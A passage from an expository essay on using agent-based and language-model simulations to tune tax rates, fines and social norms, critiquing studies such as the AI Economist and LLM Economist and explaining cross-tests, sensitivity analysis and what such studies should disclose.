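The simpler economy also shows how much the designer decides. There the cost of working l hours is proportional to l^3.5. An agent works until one more hour costs as much as it earns after tax, so hours are proportional to

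(1 − τ)^(1/(3.5 − 1)) = (1 − τ)^0.4

The elasticity is 0.4, so the flat tax that raises the most revenue is 71 per cent. If the researchers had set the parameter to 2 instead of 3.5, the elasticity would be 1 and that tax rate would be 50 per cent. The designer chooses the agents' tastes, and the agents learn what suits those tastes through reinforcement learning.

The 2021 paper claims that the framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". That is right for any response that the agents can make in the simulation. But agents in the grid world can't hide income, emigrate or lobby for a lower rate, because the program deducts the tax automatically. Evasion, the main problem in the tax society, doesn't exist there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same general point. It says the planner finds tax schedules that the formula does not, but that their ranking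 depends on the welfare measure and on leaving out responses that the simulation doesn't model.

The recommended tax rates also depend on the layout of the simulated world. In some experiments, water divides the map and only one half has both wood and stone. When the two most skilled agents started in the rich half, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the poor half, it did the reverse. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that the method adapts to circumstances, but they say their results are not ready for real policy. The dependence on layout is also a reason for a government not to copy the rates if it is unsure which map resembles its country.

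### Loopholes and a test with people

The agents found a way to pay less tax without breaking any rule, by earning a lot in some tax periods and little in others. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. If it earns nothing in one period and 200 in the other, it pays 50 + 20 = 70.

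This loophole works only where the tax rate falls as income rises, as it did in parts of the planner's schedules and under the Saez formula. The researchers did not see it under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. Agents with fixed habits, like those in the tax society, would not have revealed it.

The 2020 version also includes a test with people, which the 2021 version leaves out. Groups of four workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played for five minutes under each tax system and earned real money based on their results. The researchers used one schedule from the simulations, nicknamed "Camelback", which taxed middle incomes at high rates.

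Camelback did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so the 16 per cent lead disappeared. Its lead over having no taxes was statistically reliable. It also reliably beat all three alternatives on the measure that gives poorer players more weight.

The result is encouraging for rates that the researchers had not tuned on people, but the game differed from the simulation. Players couldn't trade, because the researchers found no trading screen that was usable enough. Walking and gathering required no effort, and building required 50 per cent more than in the simulation. People earned so much less than the trained agents that the researchers divided all the tax bracket thresholds by three. They also discarded 14 of the 125 episodes because total output was under 1,000 coins, often after connection problems. That is a risky way to choose which episodes to drop, because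 taxes can affect output, and output is half of the main score.

Unlike the trained agents, people also blocked one another's access to materials and trapped one another in corners. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the lack of trade was partly responsible, since an agent that can sell to its neighbours has less reason to shut them out. Still, a planner trained only on agents that never block anyone cannot learn which taxes make blocking more or less attractive.

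### Workers with biographies

Language models can also simulate how people respond to a policy. In the LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues give each of 100 simulated workers a short biography, which a language model wrote from US population statistics. One worker is a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. The workers' skills follow the distribution of US incomes, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, chooses how many hours each works.

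The same model acts as the planner. It reads a summary of past results and proposes a change of up to 20 percentage points in each bracket's tax rate. The workers then have a "tax year" of 128 steps to adjust, and all revenue goes back to them equally. The planner tries to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax, so poorer workers count for more.

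The experiments give direct evidence for scoring a rule only after agents have adapted to it. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare with tax years of 8 steps, 85 per cent with 64 steps and 90 per cent with 128. Lengthening them to 256 steps made no further difference. The planner had between 23 and 47 tax years in every case, so the shorter years didn't give it fewer attempts.

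In the main comparison, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US federal rates, and a schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114 per cent. Saez also did better in a second comparison, with three brackets. Karten and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions. The "Saez" label is also questionable, because they made the seven-bracket version by trying variations on the language model's own schedule and keeping the best, so it was unlikely to do worse than that schedule.

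The size of the gain over the US rates also needs careful interpretation. In that comparison, a worker loses utility whenever the language model judges that someone with the worker's biography would be dissatisfied with the taxes. The researchers set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves the worker's utility. A planner can therefore gain a great deal by choosing taxes that suit the opinions written in the workers' biographies. One worker's utility began about 30,000 units below what it would have been without the penalty and recovered nearly all of that by the end.

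The workers choose their hours in a less human way than their biographies suggest. They receive hints, for example that working less has lowered their utility, so they should work more. These hints steer the language model towards the hours that maximize a utility formula based on money and effort, much as reinforcement learning does.

Karten and colleagues argue that people's responsiveness to taxes changes when tax rates change, so the best rate changes too. The argument is sound in theory, as a small example shows. Suppose that without taxes half of all income comes from people with an elasticity of 0.25 and half from people with an elasticity of 1. The average is 0.625, so the formula 1/(1 + e) gives a rate of 62 per cent. At that rate the more responsive people earn much less, so most of the remaining income comes from the others. The average elasticity falls to 0.50, and the formula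 now gives 67 per cent. Repeating the calculation until the rate settles gives about 68 per cent. A government that measured the elasticity only once, before the reform, would set the rate at 62 per cent.

### Do the rates depend on the language model?

If two language models respond differently to a tax, a planner may recommend different rates for each. Karten and colleagues tested three models and found that Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.0 per cent of the best possible welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8 per cent and GPT-4o 98.2 per cent. They conclude that the choice of model can significantly affect the quality of the policies, but they do not compare the tax rates the models chose.

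Removing a sentence from the planner's prompt can reduce welfare more than switching from GPT-4o to a small model. The planner reached 84.9 per cent of the best welfare when its prompt included advice to explore new rates and to return to successful ones. It reached 77.9 per cent without the advice to explore and 63.0 per cent without the advice to return to successful rates.

The effect of the biographies is harder to isolate from the resulting tax rates because Karten and colleagues ran one scenario with the dissatisfaction penalty and one without, but used seven tax brackets in one and three in the other.

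Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, report that their results depended little on the choice of language model. They simulated 50 households over 120 months, with a language model deciding how much each household worked and spent. Another language-model agent set the taxes, with equality times productivity as its objective. With both language models they tried, this agent outperformed the US rates, the Saez formula and no taxes. This supports a claim about which method performs best, but the two models could still have produced quite different tax rates.

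Wang and colleagues' results also contradict the AI Economist on whether redistribution makes a society richer or poorer. In the AI Economist, having no taxes always gave the highest productivity, whereas in their simulation it gave the lowest, with unemployment above 10 per cent. However, the two studies define productivity differently (total income in one, average wealth in the other), and Wang and colleagues' simulation includes prices, wages and consumer demand.

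*Economic World Model* (2026) compares a language model that sets taxes directly with one that first tests its proposals in an economic simulator. Both aim to maximise economic output. With the simulator, the model generally chose lower income taxes and a less steeply rising schedule, and its total reward was about 6 per cent higher. Without the simulator, the model apparently relied on what it had learned about sensible taxes rather than on what worked best in that economy.

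In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) address the concern that language models can give policy advice that sounds reasonable but doesn't fit how an economy develops over time. They place a model inside six standard macroeconomic simulators and reward it according to the simulated consequences of its advice. This is better than judging the advice by how plausible it sounds, although a planner trained this way will also learn any mistakes in the simulators.

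The clearest evidence on language models as citizens comes from a simulation that doesn't tune taxes. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) puts 100 agents in a model of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where they work, shop and run businesses. The researchers repeated nine runs with the same random seeds but a different language model. Each outcome they measured either rose in all nine pairs or fell in all nine (p = 0.0039, the lowest value nine pairs can produce). Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on any outcome.

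The agents also handled money differently from people. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, which still held 96.7 per cent of it almost two weeks later. The agents spent 3 or 4 per cent of the windfall, by two separate estimates, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent. When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages barely moved and the businesses changed about 0.3 per cent of their prices.

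Regmi and colleagues set out to study AI agents in economic roles, so they don't treat the agents' low spending as a failure to imitate people. But it would be a serious failure in a simulation used to set a benefit. In a real town, people spend part of the benefit at local shops, which then earn more. These agents would keep most of the money, so a search could undervalue the benefit whatever its size.

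### Enforcement among language-model farmers

The tax authority in the tax society can catch evaders without spending any resources. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a society where agents enforce a rule on one another and must spend resources to do so.

The simulation has 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round 40 farms close, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant places. Giving beer to humans therefore puts a farm at a competitive disadvantage.

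Each farm follows a short list of principles in English, which a language model interprets. Trading partners can read each other's lists. After every round the model also revises the lists, and a principle about sharing can weaken or disappear. Chassang compared four starting lists, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each:

- Altruists give at least half of their beer to humans.
- Enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to giving at least 40 per cent.
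- Norm enforcers also refuse farms that are not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic enforcers relax their demands when average giving is below 40 per cent, and give less when a partner doesn't share.

| | Altruists | Enforcers | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer given to humans | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Beer given to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
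| Total beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Successful trades | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Chassang calls the top row the alignment share. Moving from enforcers to norm enforcers raises it by about 5 percentage points, but refused trades cut production by 17 per cent. Humans end up with almost the same amount of beer, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. A designer who measured value by this share would choose the stricter rule, but the amount of beer gives little reason to do so.

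The timing of the score also matters here. Giving declined throughout the runs and averaged about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds under each of the first three lists, so a score for the end of the run would be almost the same for all three.

A calculation from Chassang's simplified model shows why strict enforcement eventually fails. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with one another, and a fraction u of the farms is selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and invests everything, so its expected investment is u. An enforcer's expected investment is (1 − u)/2. The selfish farms grow faster once u exceeds 1/3, so enforcers need a two-thirds majority to hold their position. Pragmatic enforcers avoid this problem because they stop making demands that slow their own growth when they are losing ground.

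Chassang repeated the experiment with other language models. With Qwen3-8B, the four lists ranked in the same order by share, from 17 to 34 per cent. But norm enforcement reduced production by only 4 per cent compared with altruism, against 23 per cent with the main model, GPT-6 Luna. In one of two single runs with GPT-5 mini, ordinary enforcers did better than norm enforcers. The weaker models also received summaries of their partners' principles, so the model was not the only difference. Pragmatic enforcement kept its advantage in all these tests, but the loss of production from strict enforcement varied about fivefold.

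Chassang chose the thresholds of 40 and 50 per cent by hand. A designer could tune them as norm parameters, but the best threshold depends on how much trade it destroys, and that amount differed greatly between the tests.

### Which kind of agent to use

Learned agents are better at finding loopholes, because they try huge numbers of actions and keep those that increase their reward. But they are a weaker model of real taxpayers, who don't have a billion practice rounds or a single formula to maximise. The online players faced similar incentives to the trained agents, but earned far less and obstructed one another.

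Language-model agents adjust much faster than learned agents. In the LLM Economist, workers settled about 120 steps after a tax change. Language-model agents can also follow rules written in words and act on opinions about fairness, which learned agents have only if someone adds them to the reward. But every decision requires a call to the model. At the speed Karten and colleagues report for 100 workers, a run of 6,000 steps would take nearly seven hours and test 47 tax schedules. A full-length genetic search of the tax society could test up to 50,000 schedules in about the same time.

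Realistic-sounding behaviour is also weak evidence that language agents act like people. In one experiment by Karten and colleagues, three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. Karten and colleagues describe this as a textbook case of majority rule at a minority's expense, and count it in favour of their method. But a model trained on descriptions of this pattern could reproduce it whether or not real voters behave that way. The biographies have a similar problem, since a language model's portrayal of an entrepreneur's or a teacher's views on tax may be closer to a stereotype than to the range of views in either profession.

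Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) adds language to agents that learn by reinforcement and tests them in TaxAI, which uses real economic data to simulate households and a government. Adding language could give learned agents richer motives, but it wouldn't by itself make them respond to a tax as real taxpayers do.

To match agents' responses to people's, a designer needs evidence about people. In the simple economy with a hundred agents, an exponent of k on the cost of labour gives an elasticity of 1/(k − 1). If studies of a country's taxpayers find an elasticity of 0.25, the designer can set the exponent to 5, and the agents will respond to a small tax change about as strongly as the people in the studies did. The Lucas critique applies again if the change is much larger than any in the data.

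## Testing whether a recommended setting holds up

Designers rarely know which behaviour model is right, but they can work out how much worse a setting would perform if the model it was tuned on were wrong. They can tune one setting under each plausible set of assumptions, then score each setting under all the other sets.

### The cross-test

1. List the assumptions in doubt. In the tax society, some agents always pay, and the designer has to guess how the rest decide. They might always evade, weigh the risk or copy their neighbours. They might make up 5, 20 or 50 per cent of the population. With three candidate value metrics as well, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.
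2. Run a separate search for each combination, which produces 27 settings.
3. Score every setting under every combination, using new random runs. This gives 27 × 27 = 729 scores.
4. Turn each score into a loss, and print the losses in a table.

The fourth step is needed because a point on one metric is not worth the same as a point on another. One way to put them on a common scale is

loss = (best score − this setting's score) / (best score − score with no rules)

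where all three scores come from the same combination of assumptions. A loss of 0 means that the setting does as well as any in the table. A loss of 100 per cent means that it does no better than having no rules, and it can also do worse than that. On this scale, Montes and Sierra's equality setting has a loss of 80 per cent when fairness is the metric.

The searches take most of the computing time. At a thousand paths per second, 27 full-length searches of the tax society take about eight days, while scoring the 729 pairs with 10,000 paths each takes about two hours.

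The designer should write down the list of assumptions before running any search. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adding and dropping behaviour models until a favourite setting looks safe.

In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza propose a similar cycle for testing water policies. The designer can change inputs between runs, such as the number and types of agents, their decision models, the starting conditions and the interpretation of each value. They report no results from this cycle.

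### Choosing from the table

The losses below are invented. They compare four settings, each tuned for one of two behaviour models and one of two equality metrics (the Gini index or the wealth of the poorest agent).

| Setting, and what it was tuned for | Habit, Gini | Habit, poorest | Calculating, Gini | Calculating, poorest | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: habit, Gini | 0% | 5% | 25% | 42% | 18% | 42% |
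| B: habit, poorest | 8% | 0% | 40% | 36% | 21% | 40% |
| C: calculating, Gini | 28% | 30% | 0% | 18% | 19% | 30% |
| D: calculating, poorest | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0% | 20% | 35% |

Setting A has the lowest average loss, and setting C has the lowest worst-case loss. Choosing C raises the average loss by one percentage point but limits the worst-case loss to 30 per cent instead of 42.

The average treats all four columns as equally likely, which is itself an assumption. If the designer thinks there is a probability p that people calculate, and stays neutral between the metrics, the expected losses are

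A: 2.5 + 31p  C: 29 − 20p

and C becomes the better choice once p exceeds 52 per cent. A designer who can't say whether p is 45 or 60 per cent has no good reason to prefer A for its average.

The table also shows that the average loss is 12 per cent when only the metric is wrong and 30 per cent when only the behaviour model is wrong. The designer should therefore study how people behave before refining the definition of equality.

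Choosing by the worst loss also has a weakness, because a single far-fetched column can decide the result. Suppose the designer adds a fifth column in which half the population emigrates, and A loses 45 per cent there while the other settings lose 60 or more. A now has the smallest worst loss, even if nobody expects the emigration to happen. The designer therefore needs some evidence for every behaviour model in the table.

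A third option is to look for a setting that is good enough everywhere. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, give each value an "aspiration level", such as a 15 per cent cut in domestic water use over five years, and judge a policy by which levels it reaches and how important those values are. A designer can likewise set a limit on losses, but the result depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of 25 per cent, A passes in three columns and the others in two, while a limit of 30 per cent lets C pass in all four.

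### A compromise tuned for no single model

In the one-rate revenue model, revenue is proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^e, so the cross-test can be computed exactly. The table shows the share of the best possible revenue that each rate loses when the true elasticity differs from the assumed one.

| Tax rate | Elasticity it was tuned for | Loss if e = 0.25 | Loss if e = 0.5 | Loss if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
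| 80% | 0.25 | 0% | 7% | 36% |
| 67% | 0.5 | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 1 | 21% | 8% | 0% |
| 64% | None | 7% | 0.2% | 8% |

Of the three tuned rates, 67 per cent has the smallest worst loss. A rate of about 64 per cent has a smaller one, about 8 per cent, but it is not the best rate for any of the three elasticities, so a designer who compares only the tuned rates would miss it. It is therefore worth following the table with a search that minimises the worst loss directly.

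The two errors also differ in size. Setting the rate at 80 per cent when people respond strongly loses 36 per cent of the possible revenue, while setting it at 50 per cent when they respond weakly loses 21 per cent. A government unsure which case it faces therefore has a reason to lean towards the lower rate, which a search using only one elasticity would not reveal.

### Changing the mix of agents

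The confiscatory tax code, which takes everything and pays it back equally, shows how much a score can depend on Montes and Sierra's choice of 10 evaders.

Let q be the share of evaders, and let the authority again catch half of them at each step. Leaving out the growth of the fund, the Gini index settles at

G = (q − q²/3) / (1 + q)

| Evaders among 200 agents | Gini index | Equality score |
|---|---|---|
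| 10 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With no taxes, the equality score is 0.34 whatever the mix. The same code can achieve nearly full equality or no improvement on that score, depending on the number of evaders, which the designers picked for illustration. With 10 evaders, it scores above 0.9 and would end the search, but with 20 the search would continue.

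### Published tests of enforcement

Montes and Sierra expected the best setting to depend on the mix of agents, and cited earlier results from *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016) in support. A Markov decision process models an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible over time by choosing actions whose results are partly random. Fagundes and colleagues added norms to this model, with a penalty for each violation and a probability that the enforcer notices it. They then varied the penalties and the chance of detection, and measured how much reward an agent loses by obeying by comparing one that always complies with one that breaks a norm when it expects more reward from doing so.

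In an earlier experiment from the same line of work, *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi simulated ten selfish agents travelling along lanes. Eight norms each fix the direction of travel in one lane. The agents know the chance of detection but can't see one another, so wrong-way traffic can cause trouble. When the authority catches a violator, it imposes a fine and turns the agent around. Monitoring costs money, and the cost rises exponentially with the chance of detection and the number of agents.

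They ran a million time steps at each of several detection probabilities from 0.01 to 0.13. Fines brought in more than enforcement cost up to a probability of about 0.09, and the profit was highest at 0.03. But they warn that detection this low may leave so many violations that the norms no longer coordinate the traffic. An authority that wants to cover its costs would therefore choose a different detection probability than an authority that wants orderly lanes.

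All ten agents in this experiment are selfish, so it does not test a mixed population. If every agent complied instead, the authority would collect no fines and would lose least at the lowest detection probability available, 0.01. The profit-maximising probability would therefore fall from 0.03 to 0.01 as the population went from selfish to obedient. This could not happen in the tax society, because detection there is free.

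The results also depend on what agents know about enforcement. The agents on the lanes know the true chance of detection, but those in *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities* have to discover it by trial and error. They learn that violations benefit them when enforcement is lax, and violations gradually become less attractive as enforcement tightens. If taxpayers learn this way, a government that raises its inspection rate would see little change at first, so a ten-step simulation could make the policy look useless.

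A designer can also let the norm change as the society does, instead of looking for one number that suits every kind of agent. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman simulated agents that share a resource they can use up. The agents learn to serve their own interests, and a regulator, also a learning program, revises the norm at regular intervals to raise their total reward. More frequent revisions and harsher fines both tended to improve outcomes.

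This avoids some of the guesswork, since the regulator reacts to what the agents actually do. It still depends on the behaviour model, because all the agents are reward-seeking learners whom harsher fines deter. Agents with fixed habits would keep paying the harsher fines without changing their behaviour. Frequent revisions also suit a software platform better than a tax code, which people need to plan around.

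### Which assumption matters most

When there are many assumptions, a full table becomes too large to read. Variance-based sensitivity analysis summarises it by asking how much of the variation in a result comes from each assumption. The share due to an assumption X is

share(X) = Var(average result for each value of X) / Var(result)

The average in the numerator is taken over all the other assumptions. If that average barely changes when X changes, X's share is close to 0. Whatever is left after adding up the shares comes from interactions, where the effect of one assumption depends on another.

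Saez's formula for a flat tax, (1 − g)/(1 − g + e), is a good example because it contains one assumption about behaviour (the elasticity e) and one value judgement (g, which is higher when redistribution matters less).

| | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 66% |
| g = 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| g = 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Average | 74% | 59% | 42% | 58% |

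The column averages vary much more than the row averages. The elasticity accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the recommended rate, the value judgement about redistribution for 19 per cent, and their interaction for less than 1 per cent.

But the shares depend on the ranges that the designer enters. If better evidence narrows the elasticity to 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the elasticity accounts for only 25 per cent of the variance and the value judgement for 75 per cent, even though the formula is the same. A claim that behaviour matters more than values, or the reverse, is therefore meaningless without the ranges.

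Interactions are tiny in this example but can dominate in an agent-based model. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose values shift over time. Each person uses an AI assistant that keeps a record of their values and pulls them towards that record. The population recovered very slowly from a sudden change in social conditions when the assistants' pull was strong and their records were slow to update. A strong pull did much less harm when the records updated quickly.

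Tomašev and colleagues found this by varying the two parameters together. A designer who tested the strength of the pull only with quickly updating assistants would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

For a model with k uncertain assumptions, a standard sampling scheme needs N × (k + 2) results, where N is often in the hundreds or more. With five assumptions and N = 500, that is 3,500. Scoring one fixed tax code for each result, averaged over 500 paths, takes about half an hour in total at a thousand paths per second, but tuning a new tax code for each result takes 3,500 searches, or up to 2.8 years.

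The quick version shows which assumptions could make a chosen setting work badly, while the slow version shows which ones determine the setting recommended. A designer who doesn't have time for the slow version can try three values for each of the two or three assumptions that the quick version identifies, as in the table above. In both versions, random differences between runs also add variance, which the designer should measure by repeating some cases with new seeds.

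### Tests on people

All of these checks compare one simulation with another. If every behaviour model in the table leaves out the same thing, such as the chance to move money abroad, a setting can pass the whole cross-test and still fail with real taxpayers.

Koster and colleagues' experiment on sharing a fund is one of the few in which researchers tuned a rule on simulated people and then tested it on real ones. The rule received 951 votes, against 793 for the best rule from the two-parameter family.

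The leading rule won 54.5 per cent of the 1,744 votes. If all the votes were independent, its lead would be 3.8 standard errors from an even split. But people played in groups of four, and members of a group that had a bad experience under one rule would tend to vote against it. In the extreme case where every group voted unanimously, there would be only 436 independent votes and the lead would be 1.9 standard errors. The actual figure is between 1.9 and 3.8.

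The vote is a good test of a method that aims to please players, because the people affected judge the rule, rather than a formula. It is less informative about other values, since players could like a rule that leaves someone badly off if they are rarely that person. They also played for small sums over ten rounds and could not hide coins, leave the group or campaign for another rule, so the experiment is not evidence about how a tax would fare in a country.

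The AI Economist's planner lost its lead over the Saez formula when people played. Its simulated agents had learned to maximise a reward, whereas the players simulated by Koster and colleagues copied human decisions. The different results are what one would expect if data on human behaviour make a tuned rule more likely to hold up with real people, but two studies with different games and baselines can't establish this.

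Language-model agents need the same kind of test, to check whether they respond to a change in the rules as people do. Agents with realistic jobs, budgets and opinions may still fail it. Suppose a designer set a monthly benefit of 700 euros using agents like those of Regmi and colleagues, which spent only 3 or 4 per cent of a windfall. The agents would spend 21 to 28 euros of the benefit in local shops, while real households would typically spend between 140 and 350.

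Simulating a past reform is an inexpensive way to run such a test. Researchers give the agents only what was known before the reform, then compare the simulated response with what happened. The reform must be absent from the language model's training data, because otherwise the model may be repeating the outcome rather than predicting it. This rules out most famous tax reforms. The method also tests only changes of a size that governments have already tried.

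Even a large trial can't confirm a recommended fine to the percentage point. If about half of the participants comply, researchers need roughly 1,600 people under each of two fines to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in compliance of five percentage points at the usual significance level. To detect a difference of one percentage point, they need about 40,000 under each. A trial could therefore show that a fine of 60 per cent works better than one of 20, but it could hardly show that 61 per cent works better than 56.

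### Simulations in the hands of policymakers

A simulation can influence a policy more than its evidence justifies. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues, in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, warn that a model can become a black box that informs decisions while its users know nothing of its assumptions. It can also entrench one view of a problem and discourage people from exploring others. In the worst case, decision-makers give up their responsibility and simply follow the model's output.

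Norm tuning is especially open to the last of these dangers because it produces a recommendation, not just a forecast. A minister can adopt a recommended tax rate, such as "35 per cent for the fourth group", without making the further choice that a forecast would require. The number looks like a measurement, although a different stopping rule or random start might have produced another.

Defenders of simulation can reply that policymakers make the same assumptions without it. An official who sets a fine at 500 euros from experience also relies on beliefs about who will be deterred and what counts as success, but nobody can inspect those beliefs or test what happens if they are wrong. Kammler (2025) makes the related argument that a policy's effects are hard to foresee because people react in highly individual ways, and that a simulation lets policymakers try several policies and observe possible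 effects first.

The reply is right that intuition is no safer, but this justifies using a simulation to expose assumptions, not to pick a number. People are also more likely to argue with an official's hunch than with an optimum computed by a simulation, because the hunch carries less authority. A simulation is better than intuition only if its users can see and change its assumptions.

It helps if the designer reports how the best rate depends on people's response. "The best rate is 67 per cent" leaves out the elasticity used to calculate it. If the report instead says "The best rate is between 50 and 80 per cent, depending on how strongly people respond, and 64 per cent never loses more than about 8 per cent of the possible revenue", the minister has something to question and can see that better evidence on the response would be worth paying for.

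Noriega and Plaza suggest judging a policy by its effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability. Effectiveness is how far the policy achieves its goals. Adequacy is whether the side effects of the means are acceptable. Acceptability is how well the policy fits the values of the people who live under it and of the parties who negotiate it. Only effectiveness resembles the alignment score. The confiscatory tax code is effective with ten evaders, but would presumably fail on adequacy and acceptability.

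### What a study should disclose

Perello-Moragues and colleagues list questions that a model should be able to answer before anyone uses it for policy. They ask whether its disclaimers are explicit, whether it justifies its assumptions, whether it takes every stakeholder into account, whether outsiders can audit it, and whether its results would stand up in a public hearing. For a study that recommends norm parameters, this comes down to publishing the following:

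- **The behaviour model and the mix of agents.** The study should give the evidence for each and identify every number that the researchers set by hand. If penalties cannot deter the agents, readers need to know this before they see a recommended fine.
- **Each value metric.** This includes its formula, its zero point, the moment at which the simulation takes the score, and who chose it. A reader should be able to see what the metric ignores, such as who is rich or how many people are still alive.
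- **The limits of the search.** These are the range of every parameter, the constraints between them, the stopping rule and the number of separate searches. The study should confirm that the recommended setting respects the limits, which the published NOVA solutions do not.
- **The table of losses.** It should contain every setting and every combination of assumptions that the researchers tried, including the ones that made the recommendation look bad, along with the reasons for leaving out any obvious behaviour model.
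- **The range of near-equal settings.** If tax rates of 27 and 45 per cent score within random error of each other, the study should report both and say on what grounds it prefers one.
- **The evidence from people.** The study should say whether anyone has compared the agents' responses with human ones, for a change of what size, and in what setting.
- **The program itself.** Montes and Sierra released theirs under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so other researchers could replace the ten evaders with calculating agents and run the cross-test that the original study left out.
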